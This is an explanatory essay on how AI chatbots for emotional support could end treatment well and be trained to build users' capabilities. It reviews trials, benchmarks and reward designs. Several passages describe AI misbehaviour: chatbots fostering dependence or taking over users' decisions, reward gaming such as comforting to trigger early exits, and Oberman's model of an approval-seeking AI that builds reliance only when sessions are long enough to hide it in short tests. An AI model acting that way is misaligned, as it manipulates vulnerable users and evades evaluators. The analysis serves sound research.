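One Replika user quoted in the paper stopped talking to his companion for about a day after realising that its existence seemed to depend on him. He worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer reach it. Other Replika users have described feeling guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion. Ruth's therapist has a life outside their sessions, so Ruth is unlikely to worry that her therapist will stop existing if she ends therapy.

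These are hypotheses, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They gathered traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and included any they found plausibly harmful. The users' accounts show that some people feel guilty, but not how many do or whether a planned ending would have prevented the guilt.

Knox and colleagues also define harm in a way that makes their case easier to prove. They count a companion as harmful if the user is worse off than she would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, a companion could do harm even if it left her much better off than having nobody. The comparison requires knowing how people would fare with the better design, which researchers would first have to build and test. Knox and colleagues accept that human relationships are not a clear model, since bereavement and separation cause a great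 deal of suffering.

One paper suggests companions that become more independent over time or reach the end of a story. Some Tamagotchi, the virtual pets of the 1990s, found a partner and moved out if their owner had looked after them well. Such endings could make leaving easier. The paper also suggests a companion that wants a dignified termination once it has served its purpose, but this might make leaving harder, because it could easily make users protective. The same paper advises designers to avoid expressions of vulnerability that have this effect.

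A trial could settle some of this. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a companion whose story ends after three months or one without an ending, then compare the two groups' guilt, friendships and well-being a year later.

### Imposing an episode from outside

Researchers have already tested chatbots in treatment episodes of fixed length. In the Therabot trial, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got the chatbot or joined a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks. For the next four weeks it sent no prompts, but users could still start conversations.

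Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in Therabot users with depression and 31 percent in those with anxiety. Those figures include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, but users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at four and eight weeks. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night.

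The second four weeks resemble tapering, because the chatbot stopped contacting users first. Users could still open the app whenever they liked, so those weeks weren't a follow-up after help had ended. Heinz and colleagues also leave open how long people should use such a chatbot.

Woebot's first trial had more features of a treatment episode. In the two-week study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, the chatbot asked students at the start whether they had a goal for that period, later checked on the goal, and sent weekly charts of their mood. The students talked to it about 12 times on average. A later trial, *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, used Woebot for a fixed eight weeks, and most sessions lasted 5 to 10 minutes.

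These trials show that people will use a chatbot within a fixed programme and can improve while doing so. But the researchers supplied much of the structure by screening people, measuring their symptoms, setting the dates and, in Therabot's case, watching for emergencies. Someone who downloads an app on her own gets only the structure its developer has built in.

She also may not stay long enough to reach the end. According to *Bridging the gap*, an Australian article on mental health care for young people, the median therapeutic app keeps only 4 percent of its users after 15 days. At that rate, only a small minority would reach the planned last session of an eight-week programme.

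### Treating each conversation as possibly the last

Because many people come only once, single-session interventions aim to be useful in one meeting, though people can have more. Fosha (2004), writing about brief therapy in general, contrasts supervisors' reassurance to trainees that "there's always next session" with an ethos of working as if there won't be one.

A chatbot could end today's conversation with Ruth by giving her one thing to try tomorrow, one sign of slipping back to watch for and one person to contact if she starts to slip. She could use these even if she never opened the app again.

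The psychologist Jessica Schleider trained to give treatments lasting weeks, months or years. She changed direction after her own analysis of 50 trials with young people found that single sessions reduced depression and anxiety, according to Northwestern's *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025). Her team's later paper, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025), covers 24 reviews of single-session treatments, with 415 trials. Twenty of the reviews found a significant benefit on at least one outcome. In the 12 reviews that pooled results against control groups, the average benefit was small, at 0.25 standard deviations.

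Chatbots are closer to the sessions that people complete without a therapist, and those seem to help less with depression. Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-administered single-session interventions for mental health in young people*, found 25 trials with 5,628 participants under 26. The average benefit was 0.24 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.11 for depression. Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm. Ball and colleagues used the earliest measurement after each session, which many trials took on the same day, so their averages are weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

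*A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with symptoms of depression to one of twelve 10-minute sessions or to a lesson unrelated to mental health. Nearly all the sessions raised people's hope or motivation straight away. Four weeks later, only two had reduced depression more than the lesson did, by about three quarters of a point on the 27-point PHQ-9. Neither result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested twelve sessions.

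People who took the lesson improved by 3 points anyway. A developer that measured only its own users before and after a session could easily credit the session with that improvement. Four weeks later, people who had completed one of the sessions were, unexpectedly, slightly less ready to make changes than people who had taken the lesson. Perhaps some of them concluded that they had tried to change and it hadn't worked.

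A longer conversation about a narrower problem has done better. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot called overit with 254 adults who had been through a breakup. The chatbot fits most parts of a treatment episode into about 20 minutes. Users first fill in a questionnaire about their distress. The chatbot then asks what happened, looks for a belief that keeps them unhappy, such as "I'll never find love again", and helps them consider other explanations. Finally, it asks what feels different and says a definite goodbye. It allows at most 18 turns, and a separate call to the language model checks whether the user has reached each stage, including a natural close.

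| Average fall in breakup distress since the start | Chatbot | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points |
| After about a month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points |

The advantage shrank mainly because the comparison group caught up. Chatbot users appear to have kept their gains, so the session may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which is still worthwhile for someone in distress. But a third of participants missed the one-week questionnaire. The comparison group also had no conversation, so Menzel and colleagues can't tell whether their method helped or whether any attentive chat would have helped as much.

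A clear ending to each conversation also doesn't limit how many conversations a person has. Ruth could have a conversation that ends well every morning for a year, and a developer would have to look across her conversations to notice the pattern.

### Coming back for a different problem

The psychologist Nicholas Cummings found a way to help patients throughout their lives without treating them continuously. In Yalom's interview *Nick Cummings on the Past and Future of Psychotherapy*, recorded in 2008, Cummings says he began practising this intermittent therapy in the 1950s. He had trained as a psychoanalyst, and calculated that if he saw each patient four times a week for seven years, he could help perhaps 70 people in his lifetime.

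In intermittent therapy, a patient comes for one problem, stops, and returns if another arises. Each time, the therapist asks the patient why she has come now and what she wants, and gives her homework for that problem. Ruth might come at 30 about the motorway and at 41 because her father is dying. Her return wouldn't mean the first treatment had failed.

*Intermittent Brief Psychotherapy in an HMO Setting* (1988) studied this practice in an American health plan. Over four months, 27 percent of requests for treatment came from returning patients, most of whom had found their earlier treatment helpful. The researchers suspected that many had come back because of changes in their lives. They didn't test this, and satisfied clients are more willing to return whether or not their lives have changed.

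This model suits chatbots better than a single final goodbye, because a chatbot is easy to return to and people bring it many kinds of problems. A developer could let Ruth end her work on driving with a review and a plan, then start a new episode with its own goal when she needs one. Her questions about recipes wouldn't be part of either episode.

Defining a treatment episode by the problem works less well when the same problem keeps returning. Pan had 43 bouts of panic-like symptoms in three years and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Treating each bout as a new problem would have hidden the pattern, but treating them all as one problem would have meant that the treatment episode never closed.

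### Reviews, breaks and what the law requires

A user who doesn't want an ending could still have regular reviews. Every six weeks, say, the chatbot could show Ruth her first questionnaire next to her latest one and ask whether she wants to carry on, change the goal or try two weeks without the chatbot. The break would serve the same purpose as the one therapy experts recommend before the last session.

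Experiments with social media give some reason to think that breaks can help. Knox and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported greater well-being. In another, limiting social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression. But Ruth might lose more by giving up a chatbot that helps her get to work than by giving up Facebook, and a break that began in a bad week could do harm. She should therefore be able to choose when the break starts and to end it early.

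The law requires much less. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to give periodic notices that they aren't human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the notice must appear at least every three hours of continuous use and remind the user to take a break. The user can dismiss it and keep chatting. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

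Utah's law covers only mental health chatbots, and requires them to disclose that they aren't human, protects users' privacy and restricts advertising. The European Union's AI Act is unclear about how to classify companion chatbots. None of the three laws requires an actual break, a review of progress or a planned ending. Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for teenagers went further than California's reminder.

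Lawsuits are an uncertain substitute for such rules, and even a successful claim comes after the harm. Knox and colleagues note that American courts have mostly rejected comparable claims against makers of video games and social media, and that people whose injury is purely emotional have few remedies.

### Closure without leaving the chatbot

A reminder every three hours would also miss some of the most troublesome use. Pan once measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour and reported readings to ChatGPT. Each normal reading gave him some relief but made the next one matter more. Research on health anxiety describes the same cycle, in which reassurance briefly reduces fear but strengthens the belief that there was something to check.

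Pan and colleagues propose *closure* as a design aim, meaning a stopping point for repeated checking and requests for reassurance. A user reaches closure when he is able to stop asking the same question, even if he keeps using the chatbot.

ChatGPT managed part of this. It pointed out that he was using the monitor to reassure himself, told him to stop measuring and referred him to his doctor's advice on when to measure. His records don't show whether he stopped. On another occasion, it said he could stop monitoring if his readings stayed within a certain range for 48 to 72 hours. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. It said yes and gave him new criteria to check.

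Pan and his co-authors recommend that a chatbot take the rules for checking from the user's clinician instead of making up its own, and that it not routinely end answers by asking for another symptom or reading. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist being left, gives similar advice for a different reason, which is that loving partners don't end every turn of a conversation with a follow-up question.

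Closure carries a medical risk because a later racing heart could have a cause other than panic. A doctor interviewed for the study stressed the need to consider age, existing illness and especially the risk of heart disease before recommending this kind of support more widely. The evidence also comes from only one man, a researcher who analysed his own conversations and had monitoring devices, a counsellor and a regular doctor. He came to find some familiar symptoms less frightening and called his friends and family less often during attacks, but he was in treatment throughout.

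In the last of the 43 episodes, in June 2026, encouragement from his bandmates helped him get through panic-like symptoms around a performance without ChatGPT or a sedative. ChatGPT's records would show only that he hadn't asked it about panic that day, which would also be true if his phone had been broken.

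## Which of these practices could become training targets?

A developer can't reward a success like Pan's unless someone records it. A practice from therapy, coaching or social work can become a training target only if it produces a signal that a person or program can score, ideally before the developer replaces the model.

In the table below, "ready" means that a developer could already score the signal from conversations, but training on it might not help anyone. "Possible with new data" means that someone would first have to collect information that chatbots don't usually get. A practice is "untranslatable" if its success depends mainly on something other than what the chatbot writes.

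| Practice | Observable signal | When someone can measure it | Use in training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goals | The user confirms a goal that both could check | Same conversation | Reward | Ready |
| Crediting gains to the client | The reply traces progress to something the user did | Same reply | Reward | Ready |
| Practice outside sessions | The user reports trying the task without the chatbot | Days later | Reward | Possible with new data |
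| Tapering | The user brings a falling share of difficult moments to the chatbot | Weeks or months | Constraint | Possible with new data |
| Relapse plan | A saved plan names a warning sign, a response and a person to call | End of the episode | Constraint | Ready |
| Handover | Another person or service is still helping | Months later | Neither | Untranslatable |
| Follow-up | The user's level on the agreed goal after the help has stopped | Six months or more | Neither for single replies, but a test for comparing versions | Possible with new data |

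The signals that are easiest to collect are also the least direct measures of the result that matters. A grading model can easily check whether the chatbot asked Ruth what she did when the lorry pulled in front of her, but someone would have to ask Ruth whether she now believes that she handled it herself. The relapse plan works better as a constraint than as a reward because Ruth needs one good plan, and extra plans wouldn't protect her any better.

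Tapering is also a constraint rather than a training target, but for a different reason. If training rewarded longer gaps between conversations, a chatbot could earn the reward by being unpleasant to talk to. Limiting the share of a user's coping that involves the chatbot is safer, but it requires knowing when the user coped without it.

Handover is the hardest of these practices to turn into a training target, because someone else has to agree to it. A developer could reward a chatbot for offering to draft a message and for asking a week later whether anyone replied. But if the reward depended on successful handovers, the chatbot would score worst with users who have no family or local services, whatever it wrote.

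### What do researchers currently aim for?

*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) checked whether research on emotional chatbots collects any of this missing data. The researchers searched a preprint server for papers from 2019 to July 2026, using seven phrases such as "emotional support conversation" and "AI companion". They kept 228 papers, randomly sampled 91 in proportion to the number from each year, and had a language model classify their titles and abstracts.

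Sixty of the 91 papers built or evaluated a system. Of these, 57 aimed only to help the user feel better or feel understood. Two combined this aim with building the user's capabilities, and one aimed to improve the skills of peer counsellors. Comfort or validation was a method in 59 of the 60, problem solving in three and building the user's confidence in two. None mentioned helping users see a situation differently or connect with other people.

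The researchers then looked at how long each of the 91 papers followed its users:

| Longest evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| One reply | 38 |
| One conversation | 26 |
| Several sessions | 21 |
| Long-term follow-up | 0 |
| No evaluation | 6 |

None of the 91 measured whether users had become more capable.

These counts probably exaggerate the gap. An abstract may leave out a measure that the paper contains, and no human checked the classifications. The search phrases were also more likely to find papers about comforting people, and the search could not include clinical trials published only in medical journals. The audit is therefore better evidence of how developers of emotional chatbots present their work than of whether anyone studies lasting effects.

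Wang and colleagues also examined ESConv, a collection of 1,300 conversations in which one person supports another. Researchers often use it to develop and test emotional support chatbots. In a sample of 300 messages from supporters, 43 percent could build the other person's capabilities, but half of those were general suggestions. Only 4 percent helped the person see the situation differently, and 6.7 percent built confidence. The last third of the conversations contained little planning, consolidation or handover, which therapists concentrate on near the end. A chatbot trained on these conversations would therefore have many examples of advice to learn from, but few examples of good endings.

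### A proposal to reward what users can do

Wang and colleagues propose *capability-sustaining emotional dialogue*, in which a chatbot should support people without eroding their ability to regulate emotions, cope actively with problems, make decisions they endorse, and stay connected to others. The chatbot would still comfort people, and the researchers acknowledge that someone in acute distress that she can't control needs comfort more than exercises.

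Their model separates how a user feels from what she can do. At session *k*, she has a passing emotion *e* and a set of capabilities *c*. Together these form her state *s*, which changes by the next session:

*s*ₖ₊₁ = Φ(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *ε*ₖ)

Here *d* is the conversation, *ε* is the stress she faces outside it, and Φ is the unknown process that turns all this into her next state. A conversation can improve *e* while weakening *c*. Wang and colleagues call this the *comfort trap*, and Ruth's chatbot A, which calms her every morning, is an example.

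They would score a chatbot on four timescales:

| Timescale | What counts | With Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Empathy, grounded support, not flattering her, keeping boundaries and respecting her autonomy | Does it take her fear seriously without deciding for her? |
| Conversation | Change in signs of agency and coping from start to end | Does she finish with something she intends to try? |
| Longitudinal | Average capability over all sessions, plus a bonus for doing better than expected under stress | Can she drive more of the route in March than in January? |
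| Termination | Distress and futile attempts to restore the chatbot after it changes or closes, set against successful transfer to other support | If the company closes, does she have someone else to turn to? |

The bonus for stress makes the comparison fairer. If Ruth's father falls ill in February and she drives less than in January, an ordinary before-and-after measure would count that against the chatbot. Wang and colleagues would instead compare her driving with what they would expect from people who started at her level and had a similarly bad month.

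The four scores *J* go into a weighted sum, which training should maximise within three limits:

maximise *J* = *w*₁*J*_response + *w*₂*J*_conversation + *w*₃*J*_longitudinal + *w*₄*J*_termination

subject to Dep ≤ *δ*, Aut ≥ *α*₀ and Soc ≥ *σ*₀

**Dependence (Dep)** is the share of moments needing emotional regulation that the user brings to the chatbot rather than handling alone or with other people.

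**Autonomy (Aut)** is the share of a user's decisions involving her values in which she freely took up the chatbot's guidance, directed it by her own goals, and evaluated what it said. If Ruth asks about a new job, explains that she wants to be home by six, and then rejects half the suggestions, she has used the chatbot heavily but kept her autonomy.

**Connectedness (Soc)** is the change in how connected she feels to other people between the start and the last session.

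This is considerably better than using satisfaction ratings, because the three limits stop a chatbot's charm from offsetting users' isolation. But Wang and colleagues haven't trained a chatbot this way. They hypothesize, for example, that training on users' preferences alone would produce higher short-term ratings but more violations of the limits on dependence and autonomy. They also leave open where the limits should lie, and want users, clinicians and affected communities to help set them.

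They offer a short proof that equal scores for replies and conversations don't guarantee that users will be equally capable later. The proof uses two hypothetical chatbots whose conversations look the same to an evaluator, but one chatbot's users gain skills while the other's lose them. This is slightly odd, since identical conversations with the same people should have the same effects. The conclusion still holds, though, because different conversations can get the same score, as when Ruth rated both of her chatbots 4.5.

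### What does a user who leaves well earn?

The termination score covers four company actions: a change of model, a change of persona, a restriction and a shutdown. If Ruth stops using the chatbot because she can drive to work, none of these has occurred, so the chatbot gets no credit from this part of the formula. A company that closed its chatbot and successfully transferred Ruth to other support could score higher.

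The longitudinal score has a related problem, because it averages capability over the sessions that take place. Say Ruth's capability is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four sessions, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. Her average is 0.5 if she then leaves, but 0.65 if she stays for four more sessions at 0.8, even though she is no more capable than before. The limit on dependence might catch this, but not if she handles most bad mornings alone and just likes to chat.

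Wang and colleagues' written definition includes periods of non-use and disengagement, but their formulas fall short of it. A developer could fix both problems by measuring every user at the same point, such as a year after their first conversation, whether or not they still use the chatbot. It could also add a fifth ending, "left with goals met", which would count only if the user's goals were still met at that point.

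### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a chatbot for people with Ruth's problem. One follows a comforting policy and calms users whenever they ask. The other follows a skill-building policy, which calms users when they are in real distress and otherwise asks them to try one small thing first. Every number in this table is invented.

| Invented measure | Comforting | Skill-building | Limit |
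|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | None |
| Response score | 0.90 | 0.75 | None |
| Conversation score | 0.30 | 0.45 | None |
| Longitudinal score | 0.40 | 0.65 | None |
| Termination score | −0.30 | −0.10 | None |
| Dependence | 0.80 | 0.30 | At most 0.50 |
| Autonomy | 0.50 | 0.80 | At least 0.60 |
| Change in connectedness | −0.30 | +0.10 | At least −0.10 |

A dependence score of 0.80 means that out of 20 frightening drives in a month, a typical user turns to the comforting chatbot for 16. A typical user of the skill-building chatbot turns to it for 6 and handles the other 14 alone or with someone she knows.

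If satisfaction is the reward, the comforting policy wins by 4.6 to 4.2 and training moves towards it.

With the weighted sum and equal weights of 0.25, the skill-building policy wins by about 0.44 to 0.33. The result depends on the weights, though. A developer who cared mostly about the quality of each reply might give that a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each:

- **Comforting:** 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.40 − 0.30) = 0.670
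- **Skill-building:** 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (0.45 + 0.65 − 0.10) = 0.625

Now the comforting policy is ahead again, but it breaks all three limits, so the developer can't choose it.

Training rarely treats a limit as a strict yes or no. In the version Wang and colleagues suggest, every point of dependence above the limit lowers the chatbot's score by a penalty *λ*, and every point below it raises the score by the same amount. Leaving the other two limits aside, a *λ* of 0.1 changes the scores to 0.670 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.640 for the comforting policy and 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.645 for the skill-building one, just enough to reverse their order. The usual procedure keeps increasing the penalty for as long as the chatbot exceeds the limit.

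A developer has the satisfaction ratings by the end of the day and can estimate the response scores from transcripts. The last five rows of the table require information about users' lives over weeks or months.

### Choosing the least controlling reply

One way round the delay is to score replies for how likely they seem to foster dependence. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a system that writes five candidate replies and picks the best by this formula:

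*U* = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models supply the scores. Another component estimates how vulnerable the user is and makes one of the five candidates more cautious when the estimate is high.

Manir and Oates made up 2,000 conversations from templates, covering problems such as repeated requests for reassurance and controlling behaviour that passes for care. On 200 test examples, average utility rose from 0.162 for a model that had learned from the same data without selection to 0.412 with it:

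| Average score | Without selection | With selection | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.020 |
| Dependency risk | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.026 |
| Coercion risk | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

About four fifths of the gain came from the system being less coercive, which is useful, but only a tenth came from its making users less reliant on it. Perhaps the five candidates barely differed in how much they encouraged reliance, or the scoring model couldn't detect the difference.

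The models that picked the replies also scored the results, so some improvement was almost bound to appear. In the only independent check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the selected one in 14, when chance alone would give about 12. It is also hard to explain why selection without the cautious candidate scored 0.025, well below the model that made no selection, since picking the highest-scoring of several replies should rarely do worse than taking the first.

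The same formula can serve as a training target. Manir and Oates used it to label the better reply in each of many pairs, then trained a model to prefer those replies. That model reached a utility of 0.342 without writing and comparing candidate replies each time. Its dependency score was 2.299, so training on the formula didn't reduce dependence much either.

### When does a simulated client stop?

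Researchers often train and test counselling chatbots on clients simulated by another language model. Someone has to decide when the simulated client ends the conversation, and that decision can become a definition of success.

In *EmoTrace* (2026), the simulated client thanks the counsellor and stops once her emotions have "significantly subsided". If a developer rewarded quick endings under this rule, comforting the client would be the quickest way to get the reward. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses a rule closer to a therapist's aims. Motivational interviewing helps people find their own reasons to change. In this paper, the conversation reaches its goal when the client commits to a next step after discussing the options. The counsellor can't rush her, because she becomes unwilling to continue if it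 pushes for next steps or commitment more than three times before she is ready.

The simulated client in *PSY-STEP* (2026) outputs "exit" both when she is likely to give up on the session and when the session has sufficiently addressed her goals. A developer who counted exits as successes would therefore include some failures, the same mistake some of the therapists in Hunsley's study made. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) uses a separate language model to judge from the whole conversation whether it has reached a reasonable stopping point. This makes comparisons between simulated clients more consistent, but the judgment is still based only on the transcript.

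Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, trained a counselling model with an explicit reward:

*R* = *R*_emotion + *R*_stage

The first part of the reward grows as the simulated client's emotions improve. A separate emotion classifier checks the change, to make it harder to earn the reward without a real improvement. The second part rewards moving through the stages of a CBT session, such as setting an agenda and reviewing homework, and penalises steps that don't fit the current stage. If the simulated client's emotional score falls very low, the client leaves the session early.

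The stage reward shows that a developer can turn some of a treatment episode's structure into a training target. But the researchers worked only with single sessions, and they warn that the reward may not carry over to long-term goals. The reward also gives credit for reviewing homework whether or not the homework helped, and the simulated client had not actually done any.

All of these rules end a conversation. None of them decides when a client has had enough sessions.

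### Can a benchmark measure dependence?

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users who are becoming attached to them. The researchers had a language model play four characters, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do. In some conversations, the character gradually treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it or handed decisions over to it. In others, the character did all three or none. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

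Two AI judges rated every reply on seven signals, from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). Three signals concern dependence: accepting the role of a substitute for other people, taking over the user's decisions, and joining in repeated reassurance. One reply that scored 3 for taking over decisions told the user to come to the chatbot first because it would save time "vs. chasing opinions".

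CoMPASS also avoids the confusion over exits. Its simulated user gives one signal when the chatbot has resisted so firmly that continuing would be implausible, and a different signal when the chatbot has accepted everything.

The main judge's average scores ranged from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for an older, fast version of Grok. Models from the same company scored much alike whatever their size, which suggests that companies' training choices affect this behaviour and could change it. The main judge and the model playing the user were both Claude models, but the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order.

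That makes CoMPASS useful for comparing chatbots, but training on its scores would be riskier. The two judges used the scale very differently. In ordinary conversations, with no growing attachment, the first judge's scores averaged 0.289 and the second's averaged 1.207, so if a developer set a limit of 1.0, the same harmless conversations would pass with one judge and fail with the other. The judges also reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations.

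The other reason is that training compares replies from the *same* model. Across all 800 conversations, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.80, but much of that agreement came from large differences between companies. Within a single model, the average correlation was only 0.47, and for one model it was 0.17. A developer that used one judge's score as a reward could spend much of the training optimizing for distinctions that the other judge's scores don't reflect.

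### What do OpenAI's tests cover?

OpenAI already tests for emotional reliance, the closest match to care dependency among the major developers' published evaluations covered here. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which AI graders check whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A score of 1 means that no replies broke the rules. The model from August 15, 2025 scored 0.507, and the one that replaced it on October 3 scored 0.976.

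The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If you collect the questions someone got wrong and give them to somebody else of equal ability, the second person will usually do better.

The test acts as a constraint because it penalises forbidden replies. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians help define what is unhealthy. A chatbot could pass every test case and still calm Ruth every morning for two years, as long as it never suggested that she needed nobody else.

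OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer, broader benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. OpenAI says such conversations require, among other things, respect for people's agency. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists the benchmark among the company's safety evaluations, along with tests in which simulated users pressure the model over several turns.

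*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues in a group led from the MIT Media Lab, scored ten models on 809 behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations. Emotional support was a common strength. Learning and skill development was the weakest area, where models showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9 percent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3 percent. Much of the learning category concerns schoolwork and similar tasks rather than therapy, but the results suggest that current chatbots are closer to the comforting policy than to the skill-building one.

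These tests score what a chatbot says. None of them asks a person months later how she is managing.

### The reward comes too late

Suppose Ruth has 60 conversations with a chatbot, each with ten replies, and answers one question six months after the last conversation. Her answer, "Yes, I still drive to work", is a single piece of information about 600 replies. The training procedure has to assign credit among them, although her success may have depended on one good suggestion in week three or on help from her sister.

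By the time a former user answers a follow-up, the chatbot she used may be out of date. OpenAI replaced the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model after seven weeks. A six-month follow-up of people who stopped using it in September would have arrived in March, too late to improve that version.

Researchers have trained models in settings with many sessions, but they have not solved this problem. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) had each simulated user work through 20 problems with an assistant, one per session. After every session, the assistant wrote notes about the user's preferences, such as wanting short explanations. Training rewarded notes that captured everything the user had complained about. For one small model, adding memory lowered the success rate by 1.03 percent without this training and raised it by 3.43 percent with it.

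So training can improve help that extends over many sessions. But the reward still came right after each session, and success was measured by correct answers, fewer complaints and shorter conversations. Users had the assistant for all 20 problems, and Mehri and colleagues didn't test whether they could solve another one without it. Liu and colleagues did run that kind of test, using fractions.

Adding up rewards over a longer period doesn't help if the reward is the wrong one. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows this with a mathematical model of an AI that can only give advice. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

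*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

*η* is how strongly a message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. If a user starts by following 10 percent of the advice, *η* is 0.1 for each message, and *δ* is 0, then she follows about 69 percent after ten rounds.

The AI in this model earns approval in each round. It can use a round to answer well, or to build reliance that will bring more approval later. Building reliance gives up some approval now, so it raises the total only if enough rounds remain. In Oberman's example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. A developer who tested the AI only in short sessions would not see this behavior.

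In the model, an externally imposed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, and a memory reset removes the incentive to build reliance if it comes soon enough. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened. A reset could also erase the baseline and goals that Ruth and her chatbot use to judge when she is done.

Oberman calls the equation a caricature. In it, the person either obeys or ignores the advice, and never uses it to make a better plan of her own. A skill-building chatbot is meant to help people make such plans, so the equation shows why rewarding approval over a longer period can be dangerous, but not how a good chatbot would behave.

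Follow-up is more practical for comparing whole versions of a chatbot. The developer would randomly assign new users to the comforting or the skill-building policy and ask both groups the same question a year later. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other could still do what they came for help with. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,250 answers from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A company with millions of users could collect that many much more easily than a clinic could.

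The same trial could show which early signals are worth training on. If users who reported practising alone in the second week were more likely to be well a year later, and the policy that encouraged practice did better overall, the developer would have some reason to reward practice from then on. It would need to repeat the check after major changes, because a signal that predicts users' outcomes with one model may stop doing so after heavy training on it.

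### The chatbot doesn't see the user's life

Wang and colleagues' dependence limit can't be calculated from the chatbot's records alone. It depends on the share of Ruth's bad moments that she brings to the chatbot, and the records don't include the ones she handled by herself or with her sister. If she brings the chatbot six problems in a month, her dependence could be 6 out of 6 or 6 out of 60.

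A user's silence is just as hard to interpret. Ruth may have stopped writing because she is well, the chatbot annoyed her, she has given up driving or she has moved to a competitor. A developer that counted every departure as a recovery would reward the chatbot for driving people away, while counting every departure as a failure would reward it for keeping them.

The developer could ask former users how they are doing, but many won't answer. Suppose 1,000 people stop using a chatbot, 200 reply to a survey and 160 of those are doing well. That is 80 percent of respondents, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply are doing well, to 96 percent, if all of them are. NHS England's services take measurements at every session, but this method can't track people after their last session.

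Phones could supply some of the missing information. Location data would show whether Ruth took the motorway, and short questions sent at random times would show how she coped with a bad morning. But a company would then be monitoring people after they had stopped using its product. Wang and colleagues recognise the risk of surveillance, and want explicit consent, as little data as possible, and user control over the chatbot's memory and any follow-up. People who agree to be monitored may not be typical, so the developer would be replacing one bias with another.

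### Simulated clients are too easy to help

With simulated clients, researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight and look up each client's simulated feelings. However, Qin and colleagues found that many of these clients go from resisting to agreeing within a few turns, so a counselling model can score well just by being smooth and sympathetic.

Qin and colleagues built more stubborn clients, whose beliefs determine when they resist. A client who thinks that failing is terrible, for example, may get defensive when asked about homework. An AI judge still gave general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 the best marks with these clients. Qin and colleagues attribute this to avoidance, because the models kept the clients cooperative by giving safe explanations and asking for information instead of challenging them.

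CBT practitioners then rated a selection of the counselling systems and preferred one that combined the researchers' trained strategy model with GPT-5.4 as its writer. Qin and colleagues say these ratings contradict the AI judge. But the practitioners didn't rate the general-purpose models on their own, so the study doesn't show directly that the judge overrated them.

Better information about real users can make simulations more realistic. Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which it used to improve the simulated users. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less obvious cases, such as role-play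 about suicide.

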